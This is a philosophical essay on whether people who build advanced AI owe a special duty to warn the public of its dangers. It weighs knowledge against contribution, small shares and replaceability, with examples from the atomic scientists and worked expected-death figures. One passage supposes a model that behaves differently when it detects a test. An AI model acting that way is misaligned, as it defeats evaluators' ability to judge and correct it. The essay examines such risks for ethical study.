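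Persson and Hedlund ask only whether the five principles can apply to AI, not which is best, so the count of four out of five does not show that the knowledge view is right. They also raise a problem for anyone who thinks that builders have a special responsibility. Responsibility brings influence, and builders already have more influence over AI than most people. A duty to warn largely avoids this problem, because a builder who tells people what she knows makes them less dependent on her judgement.

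Some people argue that even those who don't build AI have a duty to speak about it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Political Philosophers*, published by Justice Everywhere, Alexandru Volacu argues that political philosophers should engage the public on AI. He thinks they are well placed to do so because they study how to design institutions, are good at spotting objectionable arrangements and can offer a more independent view than officials or companies. He allows that the duty may fall on them as a group, so that not every philosopher has to drop her other work. Most builders lack this independence, so contributing to AI can make a person a less suitable adviser. But philosophers mostly discuss dangers that are already public, and they can't learn what an unreleased model can do just by being independent.

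### Separating the two grounds

Suppose an AI company is about to release a model that can take control of the pumps at a waterworks, and has told nobody outside the company about this ability. Leila works for an independent testing firm. She discovered the danger but had no part in building the model. Owen wrote some of the software that trained it, but he has since moved to another department and knows only what newspapers have reported about the model.

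Leila knows about the danger but did not help build the AI, and she should warn the regulator. Owen helped build it but does not know about the danger, so he has nothing to tell the regulator. Knowledge can therefore create a duty to warn even in someone who did not contribute, while a contributor without that knowledge cannot give a useful warning.

Owen may still have a duty to find out. A gardener who lights a bonfire, unlike his neighbour, should check that it is out before going to bed. Defenders of the knowledge view could reply that Owen should ask questions because he has colleagues who can answer them. But suppose a company lawyer who never worked on the model knows the same colleagues. Owen still seems to have more reason to ask, because he helped build it.

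Compare Leila with Greta, an engineer who trained the model and has read Leila's results. If an anonymous email would persuade the regulator to delay the release, both should be willing to send it, and Greta's role in building the model makes no difference. If the regulator will act only on a signed statement, and whoever signs will never work in AI again, then on the knowledge view they still have the same duty. Someone who thinks contribution matters could say that Greta must be willing to sacrifice more, that she should be the one to sign if one statement is enough, or that the victims of an attack could complain about her silence in a way that they could not about Leila's.

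### Three possible differences

Barry's swimming-pool cases support the claim about how much someone must sacrifice, and Barry and Øverland call it "fairly uncontroversial" that someone who had pushed the child into the pond would have to make quite a large sacrifice to save him. They do not argue for this, but duties not to harm people can be very demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* gives the example of someone who can save her own life only by intentionally killing an innocent person. If she has a duty not to kill, she must accept her own death. Greta's silence is much less direct than a killing, but if she would be helping to cause the deaths, her duty to speak may resemble the duty not to kill more than Leila's does.

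Leila is an imperfect comparison, however, because finding dangers is her job. Rulli and Millum point out that firefighters and doctors have more demanding duties to rescue than other people, partly because they chose their roles. Leila's job might therefore give her as demanding a duty as Greta's contribution gives Greta. The caterer is a better comparison. Suppose she understands the report, the regulator would believe her, and she too would lose her livelihood by signing. It seems harsher to insist that she sign than that Greta sign.

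The number of people at risk complicates this judgement. If a signed statement had a one in a hundred chance of preventing an attack that would otherwise kill 10,000 people, signing would save 100 lives on average. Many would say that even the caterer should give up her job for that. If the chance were one in a million, signing would save a hundredth of a life on average, and she could probably stay silent. Contribution matters most between these extremes, where the expected benefit is too small to oblige a bystander to give up her career but may be large enough to oblige Greta to. People who reject the use of averages here will draw the boundaries differently, but they still need to decide how much a bystander owes before they can say that a builder owes more.

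The claim that Greta should go first is more persuasive. If either signature would do and both women would lose equally by signing, the knowledge view gives no reason to choose between them, and we might as well toss a coin. But Leila could fairly object to a coin toss, because Greta helped create the problem. If Leila were about to retire and would lose almost nothing, though, it might make more sense for her to sign and for Greta to support her by confirming the results.

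Even if one person should warn the public first, others may still have a duty to do so. The philosopher Liam Murphy argues that when others fail to do their share, a person need not do more than she would have had to if everyone had helped. Barry and Øverland reply that unfairness between helpers does not reduce what each owes to the person in need. If they are right, Leila cannot stay silent just because Greta ought to have spoken, although there is still a limit to what Leila must give up. A single warning is also rarely enough, since a second person who confirms the first makes both more credible.

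The victims' complaint is the weakest of the three differences. After an attack, a man whose child had died could tell Leila, "You knew, and you let it happen." To Greta he could add, "And you helped to make it." But using this addition as evidence that Greta had a stronger duty to warn seems circular. Unless building the model gave her that stronger duty, the man has two separate complaints, one about her work and one about her silence, and he can make the second against Leila too. He also can't be sure that he would have been better off without Greta, since hundreds of others worked on the model. His complaint may show that people see a connection between the building and the silence, but it doesn't explain the connection.

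### How the atomic scientists reasoned

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs had to decide for themselves what they owed the public. In June 1945 seven of them at the University of Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the American government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island instead. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (2020), their report went to the committee advising President Truman a month before the first bomb test.

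Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, based their duty mainly on knowledge. They described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" unknown to the rest of mankind, and said that they *therefore* felt it their duty to speak. They added that their acquaintance with the science obliged them to offer suggestions. Contribution appears only in the next paragraph, where they wrote that scientists could once "disclaim direct responsibility" for how others used their discoveries but no longer could. Even there, their reason was that nuclear power was far more dangerous than any earlier invention.

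The report was secret, and the law forbade its authors to show it to unauthorised people, so it was not a public warning. According to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*, Truman's advisers reconsidered the matter on 21 June and reaffirmed that there was no alternative to using the bomb. The government released the report early in 1946, with some passages censored.

Leo Szilard, another of the seven, came even closer to the knowledge view the following month, when he asked colleagues to sign a petition to Truman. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) wrote that the public's ignorance "increases our responsibility", because only people who had worked on atomic power were in a position to form an opinion. He added that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against the Nazis, even though protesting would have risked their lives, whereas the scientists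 would risk little more than their superiors' displeasure.

The physicist Edward Teller refused to sign Szilard's petition, arguing that "the accident that we worked out this dreadful thing" should not give scientists a voice in how to use it (Teller 1945, *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request*). He thought that the decision belonged to the people as a whole, and that scientists should make the facts known to them. He also suggested that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to inform them, but a duty to inform people cannot override every other duty. Decades later he changed his mind about Szilard, writing in his memoirs that those who worked on the bomb "bore a special responsibility" (quoted in Wellerstein 2012, *Martian perspectives*).

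After the war, scientists could appeal to the public directly. Szilard and Albert Einstein founded the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists in 1946 to teach people about the dangers of nuclear weapons, according to National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein*. In a letter asking for donations, Einstein (1947) wrote that "our generation has brought into the world the most revolutionary force" since the discovery of fire. A generation includes everyone alive at the time, so this is not clearly a confession by scientists. Einstein also wrote that scientists had an "inescapable responsibility" to help their fellow citizens understand atomic energy, but he did not say whether this was because they had created the danger or because they understood it. The letter by itself gives only uncertain support to the view that contribution creates the duty.

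Einstein was much clearer when he launched the campaign at a press conference in November 1946. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) quotes him as saying that the committee was acting on the heavy responsibility physicists had taken on "by the creation of the atom bomb". The committee wanted the public to know six things, including that there was no military defence against the bomb and that other countries could work out how to make it.

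Einstein never worked on the atomic bomb, which makes him an odd spokesman for its builders. Open Culture's *Listen as Albert Einstein Calls for Peace and Social Justice in 1945* (2013) explains that he had signed a letter in 1939 urging President Roosevelt to speed up nuclear research. In a December 1945 speech, transcribed in the American Institute of Physics' *Einstein Speaks on Nuclear Weapons and World Peace*, he said that "we helped in creating this new weapon". Either he thought that signing the letter made him a contributor, or he was speaking for physicists in general, including some who had built nothing.

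It makes sense that the scientists came to base their duty on contribution rather than knowledge. In June 1945 hardly anyone outside the project knew about the bomb, so they could explain their duty by what they knew. By 1947 everyone had heard of Hiroshima, and physicists had less to reveal. If knowledge had been their only reason, their duty should have weakened, but they used stronger language. Franck and his colleagues had felt obliged to offer suggestions. The American Institute of Physics' *Einstein was suspected of disloyalty and publicly opposed McCarthyism* quotes an undated passage in which Einstein says that scientists who helped to make weapons more destructive must "do all in our power" to prevent their use. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, wrote that physicists "have known sin", as Time's *science expiation* reports.

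This is evidence of how builders saw their duty, but it does not prove them right. They may have talked about contribution after the war because they felt guilty, or because confessing is a better way to appeal for donations than claiming expertise. A government committee, by contrast, would want to hear from experts. Nearly all the builders both knew about the danger and had helped to create it, so they seldom had to say which mattered more.

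### If both grounds count

Knowledge and contribution probably both matter, as they do in Miller's theory, where capacity and causal responsibility are two of six factors. Knowledge gives a person something to warn people about, and contribution gives her a reason to find out more, to speak before others do and to accept a greater loss. They can also strengthen each other. A builder who learns that her model can poison a city's water has a reason to speak that the caterer lacks, but a builder who knows nothing about the danger cannot act on that reason until she learns more.

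Defenders of the knowledge view can accept almost all of this when warning the public requires little sacrifice. They disagree with pluralists mainly about warnings that require a large sacrifice. Pluralists have not said how much more a builder must give up in those cases, or whether a junior engineer who knows a great deal has a stronger duty than a senior researcher who knows little.

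## Whether one researcher's share is too small to count

A junior engineer might accept that contributors owe more than bystanders but argue that she contributed too little for this to matter. Thousands of people build advanced AI, and she might say her own work changes the danger so little that she owes no more than any well-informed outsider. She can still accept that the builders together create a serious danger. Her objection also differs from the argument that someone else would have taken her job, because it depends on people who are actually contributing, not on hypothetical replacements.

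### Three ways to measure a share

How small a share is depends on how we measure it. In an invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, Hannah is one of 10,000 builders whose work creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 1% of 8 billion, or 80 million.

| Measure | Calculation | Hannah's figure |
|---|---|---|
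| Equal share | Expected deaths divided by the number of builders | 8,000 |
| Marginal contribution | 8 billion multiplied by the fall in probability if Hannah alone stopped, here one in a hundred million | 80 |
| Threshold | The chance that her work takes the field past the point where a catastrophe becomes possible | Almost certainly 0, with a tiny chance of 80 million |

Under the threshold measure, nobody can build the dangerous system until the field has made a certain amount of progress. Hannah's work probably changes nothing, because the field will either reach that threshold without her or miss it even with her help. But if her work is what gets the field to the threshold, it raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 1%. If there is a one in a million chance that her work is decisive in this way, it causes 80 deaths on average, which is the marginal figure. If the chance is one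 in 10,000, it causes 8,000, which is the equal share. Much of the dispute about small shares is therefore about how likely a single contribution is to be decisive.

The expected deaths that each builder adds individually need not sum to the total. If each of 10,000 builders adds 80, the sum is 800,000, which is 1% of the 80 million expected deaths. The other 99% are not counted in any builder's figure, although the builders created that danger together.

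### Why small chances count

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes five mistakes in what he calls moral mathematics. One is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. He imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them, and four are already on their way. You could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you join, your equal share as one of five rescuers is 20 lives, more than the ten you could save elsewhere. But the other four will save the miners without you, so if you join, the ten will die and no more miners will be saved.

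In a second case, only four people can reach the platform, and you are one of them. Your equal share of the rescue is now 25 lives, and you could save 50 elsewhere. But if you go elsewhere, all hundred miners die. Parfit concludes that you should choose the act that leaves the most people alive, and that each of the four rescuers can count as saving a hundred.

Hannah's equal share of 8,000 is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if she stopped. Parfit's second case also shows that a marginal contribution can be larger than an equal share. If the danger depended on a breakthrough that a team of four could not have made without every member, each member's marginal contribution would be the whole danger. A builder cannot tell whether her share is small just by counting her colleagues, because the answer depends partly on her work.

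Parfit also thinks it is a mistake to ignore very small chances. He cites an estimate that one vote in a large marginal state has about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election. There were roughly 200 million Americans when he wrote, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice the average benefit to each American of that candidate winning. An altruist therefore has reason to vote unless the burden on her is greater than that.

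Parfit's other example is closer to AI. Suppose each of the many components in a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. If engineers ignored chances of that size, and there were many reactors, a catastrophe would follow fairly soon. Parfit thinks it may be reasonable to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million people.

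By this reasoning, Hannah's marginal figure of 80 deaths is not too small to count, and seems small only beside the 80 million. If a bridge engineer learned that her design would kill 80 people on average, nobody would tell her to ignore those deaths because other engineers' designs were killing more. People who reject expected values when the probabilities are this tiny will not accept the comparison. Hannah would also need some reason to believe the figure, which nobody could calculate with any confidence in real life.

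### How likely one person is to be decisive

The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that people often underestimate the effect of their own actions when thousands of others are doing the same thing. His main example is buying a factory-farmed chicken. A butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold about 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more birds. On average, each purchase causes one more chicken to suffer. A bigger crate would not change this average, because each purchase would be less likely to trigger an order but the order would be proportionally larger.

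Kagan allows an exception for a shopper who knows for certain that the day's sales will not be a multiple of 25. Her purchase would make no difference to the chickens, so he would have no objection of this kind to it.

By Kagan's reasoning, Hannah's expected effect would equal the average effect, or 8,000 deaths. That would be correct if nobody had any idea how many builders the dangerous system needed, and every number up to 10,000 was equally likely. There would then be a 1 in 10,000 chance that it needed all of them, including Hannah. But builders usually know more than this about their own projects, and nothing adjusts the danger to the number of people working on it, as the butcher in Kagan's example adjusts his orders to his sales.

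Budolfson (2018) makes a similar point against Kagan in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. He imagines a man called Richard who prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts a month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000 this month. A customer who knows this can be almost certain that her purchase will not make him print more. For her purchase to add an average of one shirt to production, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the extra 5,000 shirts, and the real chance is far lower. Budolfson thinks that waste in the supply chain makes the market for chickens more like Richard's business than Kagan supposes.

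AI companies may have buffers too. Suppose Hannah's employer has 500 engineers on a model that 400 could finish by the same date, because everyone is waiting for a new data centre. If this lowers the chance that her work is decisive to one in a billion, her expected death toll falls from 80 to 0.08. So the small-share objection can succeed on Kagan's own terms if Hannah has evidence of a buffer, but having many colleagues is not enough evidence.

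The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) replies that buffers like Budolfson's do not make a group's duty differ from its members'. If a buffer leaves one person with no reason to change her behaviour, it leaves the group with none either. For example, under his rule Richard would print 20,000 shirts even if all his customers stopped buying. Hannah's situation is only partly like theirs. If a hundred engineers could leave her project without delaying it, their leaving together would have no more effect than Hannah leaving alone, but the danger would go away if all 10,000 builders stopped.

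*Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, by Nefsky, also discusses Budolfson's argument about timing. If someone's car journey takes the world past a threshold for climate damage, other drivers would have taken it past the same threshold an instant later. Hannah could likewise say that without her the dangerous model would have arrived only an hour later. Nefsky answers that global emissions may one day peak and then fall. If the peak came exactly at a threshold, the world would never have crossed it without that journey. The same could be true of AI if governments agreed to halt development on a certain date.

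A delay could be valuable even if it doesn't permanently prevent anything, because safety researchers could use the time. If each year of delay let them lower the 1% risk by a tenth of a percentage point, an hour would save about 900 lives on average, and a week about 150,000. By this measure, Hinton's "week or two" would be an enormous contribution today, but in the 1980s it would probably have delayed safety research as well.

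Nefsky objects to relying on expected values mainly because they ignore the rest of a person's life. Ms. Lavish drives her SUV for fun most Sundays. Ms. Green hardly ever drives, but occasionally takes an old car to the woods to hike. If one of Green's trips produces the same emissions as one of Lavish's and is equally enjoyable, the two trips have the same expected value. Going by expected value alone, we must condemn both or neither, but most people would criticise only Lavish. Nefsky thinks we need an "imperfect" view instead. In moral philosophy, an imperfect duty usually leaves a person some choice about when and how to fulfil it.

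This matters for warnings as well as for building. If one engineer has spent years briefing regulators and another has never warned anyone, then by expected value both have the same reason to send the next warning. It seems fairer to let the first engineer rest, but some warnings are too important for that. If she alone had evidence that could stop a dangerous release next week, her past briefings would not excuse her from sending it.

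### Contributing without making a difference

Perhaps Hannah's work really makes no difference. This could be a case of overdetermination, in which more people contribute than the outcome needs. In Parfit's simplest example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Since it is absurd to conclude that neither did wrong, Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that *together* harm someone.

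Parfit applied this idea to a case he called the Harmless Torturers. A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the current to each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the change from a single press, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit thought each torturer acted as wrongly as if he had inflicted all of one victim's pain himself.

Kagan denies that such a case is possible. The victim feels no pain with the current off, so if no step felt different from the one before, he would still say he was in no pain after the thousandth. But by then he is in agony, so at least one step must have felt different. Each torturer might have made a step that mattered, which puts the torturers in the same position as the butcher's customers.

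Nefsky disagrees with attempts to explain these cases by each person's effect. Francis (2020), in *Responsibility for Climate Change*, sets out one of Nefsky's arguments using a factory whose pollution spreads so thinly that nobody breathes in more than one molecule of it. The factory's effect is the same whether or not thousands of other factories are polluting, and if it were the only one, nobody would fall ill. This is an objection to the view that the factory does a minute harm to millions of people and that these harms add up.

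The dispute about undetectable pain matters less for AI than it might seem. If Hannah's work raises the probability of a catastrophe even slightly, that increase counts whether or not anyone can feel it. Parfit's ideas about groups are relevant mainly if her work does not change the probability at all.

Torturers are also a bad model for builders, because torturers mean to cause pain. Builders are more like Parfit's fishermen. Each fisherman takes a few more fish from a lake than he should, thinking the effect on the others is too small to matter, and within a few seasons hardly any fish are left. None of them wanted this or believed he was doing wrong.

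Even so, it is hard to say who belongs to the group that creates a danger. Parfit proposed that it is the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This rule sensibly excludes the dancer Fred Astaire, who had nothing to do with the shooting. But suppose the dangerous system takes 9,000 of the 10,000 builders to make. Any 1,001 of them could have prevented it by refusing, so there is no single smallest group, and we cannot use the rule to decide whether Hannah is in it. Parfit recognised that his rule was incomplete in such cases.

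He later went further and gave up the whole approach. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. Anyone who uses his earlier argument to show that Hannah has a special duty must therefore defend it without his support.

Barry and Øverland offer a simpler account. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry describes ten people who push a boulder off a hill and crush the people below, although any five could have moved it. He says all ten contributed to the deaths, because a contributor is anyone in the set of people who *actually* bring about an outcome. The same holds in his polluted river example if ten people dump waste and five loads would have been enough to kill the woman downstream. Barry thinks we would "rightly scoff" at a polluter who said she would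 have died anyway.

Holly Lawford-Smith, a critic Barry is answering, holds that someone is responsible for a harm only if her conduct made the difference. She argues that a group may have enabled a harm even though no particular member did. Her view has the awkward result that adding five polluters to a group of five could release all ten from responsibility. Barry's view is more plausible here, and on it Hannah cannot deny that she contributed just because the project had more engineers than it needed.

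But each person on the hill supplied a fifth of the force needed, while Hannah did perhaps a nine-thousandth of the work. Barry's example shows that she can be a contributor, but it doesn't show how much she owes for contributing.

Some philosophers argue that causation comes in degrees. Alex Kaiserman distinguishes two ways of measuring it. The first is how far the outcome depended on the cause, which resembles marginal contribution. The second is how large a part the cause played among the conditions that together produced the outcome. By the second measure, each person in a group can have a real share even if none of them made a difference. Kaiserman has also argued that people who wrongfully cause a loss should be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to it. Carolina Sartorio replies that causation does not come in degrees, so it is a mistake to base what people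 owe on how much of a cause they were.

Sartorio's view would remove the small-share objection in its usual form, because no builder could be a smaller cause than another. Hannah might still owe less than the person who directs her project, since they could differ in what they controlled, what they knew and what risks they chose to take. If Kaiserman is right, Hannah's small share weakens the part of her duty that comes from contributing, but neither view implies that a small contributor owes nothing.

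Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, raises a difficulty for accounts that depend on outcome-responsibility. She thinks that when many people cause a harm without coordinating, as with climate change, nobody is outcome-responsible for the whole harm. Builders at rival companies may be in this position, but colleagues at one company are not, since the company coordinates their work and can itself be responsible for the result.

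Kahn argues that because one person's restraint achieves so little, people who contribute to such harms should work with others to create bodies that can prevent those harms reliably and fairly. A builder who tells the public why AI needs better regulation would be doing something of this kind. Her small share would be a reason to speak out, since she could hardly reduce the danger by resigning.

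### What a small share can require

If people's duties are proportional to their contributions, a small share may still support a duty that requires little. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, defend a version of this view for AI and other complex technologies. They argue that because many organisations and people develop, supply and use such a technology, and none of them controls or understands all of it, each should have responsibility in proportion to its part. They also separate diagnosing a risk from responding to it, so someone who cannot solve a problem may still have a responsibility to tell others about it.

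This applies to an engineer like Hannah, who could not make a model safe by herself but might notice that it behaves differently when it detects a test. She could reasonably say that fixing the problem is not her job, but she would not have that excuse for failing to mention it.

However, Custers and colleagues mean signals to the other parties involved, not to the public. A researcher can tell a safety team about a strange test result in an afternoon, but she may lose her career if she tells a newspaper. So a defender of the small-share objection can agree that Hannah must report what she finds to those parties, and still deny that a tiny contribution could oblige her to risk her career by going public. Custers and colleagues also worry that wider liability might discourage innovation.

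This reply is right about the part of her duty that comes from contributing. If Hannah and a bystander had the same evidence, her one ten-thousandth of the work could justify asking only a little more of her than of the bystander. She might have to spend longer finding someone who would listen, or put up with an angry manager, but her contribution alone would hardly require her to give up her livelihood if the bystander didn't have to.

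The warning can, however, do more good than the work did harm. Suppose Hannah has found that her company's tests miss a serious fault, and publishing this would have a one in 100,000 chance of leading to measures that halve the 1% risk. Her warning would save 400 lives on average, five times the 80 deaths that her work would cause. How much good she can do depends on her evidence and on who is listening, and a junior engineer may have better evidence than the head of the company.

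The objection can also apply to the warning itself. Nefsky notes that one more signature on a petition, or one more person at a protest, seldom appears to change what a government does. In Parfit's example, volunteers fill a cart with water for thirsty men, and once it is full, someone who arrives with another pint has no reason to pour it in. If thousands of researchers have already signed a letter saying that AI is dangerous, Hannah may likewise have little reason to risk her job by adding her name, unless she can also reveal the fault in her company's tests.

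## Whether "someone else would have done it" cancels the duty

Hannah might accept that her share of the work is large enough to count but still say her work made no difference, because the company would have hired another engineer if she had turned the job down. Hinton called this the "normal excuse". It depends on being replaceable, so even someone who did half the work alone could use it if another person would have done that work instead.

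Governments use this excuse when they sell weapons. Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, calls it the inconsequence argument, which holds that an oppressive regime will get its weapons from somewhere, so the sale makes no difference to the harm it can do. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* examines British politicians' argument that arming Saudi Arabia may even be laudable. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, thinks similar reasoning helps explain why AI companies carry on although their leaders know the risks. He quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". Häggström adds that explaining the companies' conduct does not excuse it.

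### George and the keener rival

In his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", the British philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a scientist considering a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that people could use the same excuse to defend almost any wrong, since somebody will always take a job as a hired killer or as an overseer of a gas chamber. Yet he thinks the excuse is very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover's own view is that an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong.

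Glover, drawing on an argument by the philosopher David Lyons, rejects the obvious objection, "What if everyone did that?" The scientist is proposing that a scientist may take a job working on chemical weapons when somebody equally qualified would otherwise take it, not that all scientists should do such work. The more fully we describe what he is doing, the more closely the answer to "What if everyone did that?" matches the answer to "What if he does that?"

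Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, describes a case that strengthens the excuse. George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and struggling to find work, and the strain is harming his small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder, so George would slow the work down by accepting. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's well-being, think he obviously should accept. Williams objects that they leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves.

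Some AI companies began with reasoning like George's. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI began partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI out of distrust of OpenAI. But George keeps his rival out of the laboratory by taking the job, whereas starting a new AI company did not stop the existing ones. DeepMind carried on after OpenAI started, as did OpenAI after Anthropic started.

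The risks from different companies' releases may add up. Suppose each release of a new model has an independent 2% chance of destroying the world. If one company releases a model because a rival will release one anyway, the two releases together create a risk of about 4%. After 35 releases, by any mix of companies, extinction is more likely than survival. The excuse that someone else would have done it works much better for an employee competing for a single post than for her employer.

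In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) defends this argument as it applies to employees. In his example, Sophie is considering an engineering job at a petrochemical company so that she can give much of her salary to charity. If she turns it down, someone else will take it and cause at least as much pollution. So taking the job makes nobody worse off and benefits the people who receive her donations. MacAskill thinks that even the people harmed most by climate change would ask her to accept if they knew the facts.

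MacAskill does not extend this argument to careers he calls reprehensible, such as working as a hit man. The argument also changes if a worker affects *who* gets hurt. A financial trader who speculates on wheat may do no more harm than his replacement would have, but he may harm different people. This second limit would not apply to an AI engineer if the catastrophe killed everyone, because the victims would be the same whoever built the system. Still, MacAskill asks only which career a person has most altruistic reason to choose, not what Sophie owes people once she has started work.

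Glover himself answers the weapons scientist by looking for side effects. If the scientist refuses, he can do more useful research, and his refusal may make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues. If he accepts and works slowly on purpose, he will have to deceive his employer constantly, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. He will also look like a hypocrite if he campaigns against the research. Arms sales may have side effects too. Christensen argues in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that they can cause "expressed harms", which add up even where material harms only replace one another. Similarly, a respected researcher who joins an AI company may improve its reputation in a way her replacement could not.

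Williams doubts that side effects matter much for someone as obscure as George. Glover concedes that they may not always be enough, particularly for a scientist with a large family, no influence and little chance of other work. A refusal by someone like the philosopher Bertrand Russell might matter a great deal, but most people attract less attention. The excuse may therefore work for some junior engineers, at least as a defence of taking the job.

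### Permission, blame and repair

Suppose George takes the job. He might use the excuse to claim that he was permitted to take it, that nobody should blame him, or that he has no special duty to deal with the dangers his work creates. People easily confuse these claims, but he could be right about permission and blame and still be wrong about the duty.

An act can be wrong even if someone else would have done it anyway, though this is not always so. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a man whom a hitman is about to shoot. On most moral theories that look beyond consequences, it would still be wrong for you to shoot him first. Building AI is not like murder, however, so an engineer can more plausibly say that her job was acceptable if nobody would have been safer without her.

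Whether she escapes blame depends more on what she knew and why she acted. An engineer who took the job for the salary, and learnt only later that a hundred other people had applied, cannot say that she took it because someone else would have. Glover makes a related point when he distinguishes judging acts from judging people. We can admire a man for refusing to do something terrible even if we think he should have done it. We can also excuse someone who made the wrong choice for decent reasons. (Psychologists can test in experiments whether people really do blame replaceable contributors less.)

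Being justified in causing harm, or not being to blame for it, does not remove a duty to repair it. Susan may be justified in dumping waste in the river to keep her job and still owe compensation. The gardener whose bonfire burned the shed is not to blame, but he should pay for the damage. There are three reasons to think George is in a similar position.

Honoré's principle of taking the rough with the smooth applies to George, who keeps the rewards of his work. His rival would have earned the same salary and perhaps won the same prizes, but George does not conclude that he has no claim to them. If the rival's existence doesn't remove George's connection to what he earned, it is hard to see how it could remove his connection to the danger.

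Another problem with George's excuse is that his rival could have used it too. If George had turned down the job, the rival would have made the weapons and would have had the duty to help deal with any danger they created. He could then have said that George would have taken the job if he hadn't. If both excuses worked, neither man would owe anything, whichever of them did the research. It makes more sense to say that whoever takes the job also takes on its duties.

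The last reason applies to people who claim to be better than their replacements. MacAskill cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the proceeds to save 1,200 Jews. His defence depended on what he did after taking the position. An AI researcher who says that a less scrupulous person would otherwise have her job must likewise behave more scrupulously than that person would. If she finds a serious danger and keeps quiet, as the replacement would have, she loses much of her reason for being there.

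### Jill, Andy and the trench

Pre-emption occurs when one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Jill shoots Bob, and if her shot had not hit him, Andy's would have. Barry says that Jill still harmed Bob. This is pre-emption rather than overdetermination because Andy's shot contributes nothing to Bob's death. Hannah's potential replacement is like Andy. He might have trained the model, but he was doing something else, and Hannah trained it.

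A defender of the excuse could accept all this but reply that the case settles only who killed Bob, not what Hannah owes for a risk that everyone would have faced anyway. Barry's theory gives this reply some support. Barry thinks contributors owe more than bystanders because their victims would have been fine without them. But without Jill, Andy would have shot Bob.

Barry accepts that this matters when there are more polluters than are needed to poison the river. Susan may add her waste if that is the only way to save two strangers and enough other people will poison the water anyway, but not if the woman downstream would otherwise survive. He concludes that people whose contributions make no difference have weaker responsibilities than other contributors, but significantly stronger ones than people who were not involved. If the same holds for pre-emption, a replaceable engineer owes less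 than an irreplaceable one but more than the caterer who found the test report.

That is a reasonable compromise for engineers, but it seems wrong for Jill. Nobody would tell Bob's widow that Jill owes her less because Andy was also waiting with a gun. Perhaps this is because Jill meant to kill Bob, so it helps to consider a case without malice.

A cable company pays Jill to dig a trench across an unlit pavement. If she had turned down the job, Andy would have dug the same trench the same day. That evening she realises that nobody has put a barrier round it. Pedestrians are in no more danger than if Andy had dug it, but that doesn't justify her going home and leaving it open. She can still make it safe, and what Andy would have done has no effect on how many people will fall in if she doesn't.

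Whether someone else would have done Hannah's work is relevant to whether she should have taken the job. Once the model exists, though, she has to choose between warning people and staying silent, and her warning could still be useful even if another engineer would have replaced her. Being replaceable may still affect how much she should sacrifice to warn people. If Barry is right about polluters, the part of her duty that comes from contribution is weaker when she made no difference.

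### What a week is worth

The excuse also assumes that a replacement would have worked just as fast. Suppose that finding one would have held up the field by a week, so Hannah's work brought a possible catastrophe forward by a week. If there is a 1% chance of the catastrophe, and it would kill all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is

8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 7/365 ≈ 1.5 million person-years.

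A person-year is one year of one person's life, so this equals about 19,000 lives of 80 years each. The calculation includes only the week of life that people would lose by dying sooner, not the possibility that someone would have used that week to make AI safer.

Divided among 8 billion people, the expected loss is about an hour and 40 minutes each, which Hannah might call too little to matter. An example from Glover answers her. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are having lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. Before their next raid, the bandits begin to have moral doubts, so this time each takes just one bean from every bowl. The villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm, even though no villager could notice the one bean he took from each bowl.

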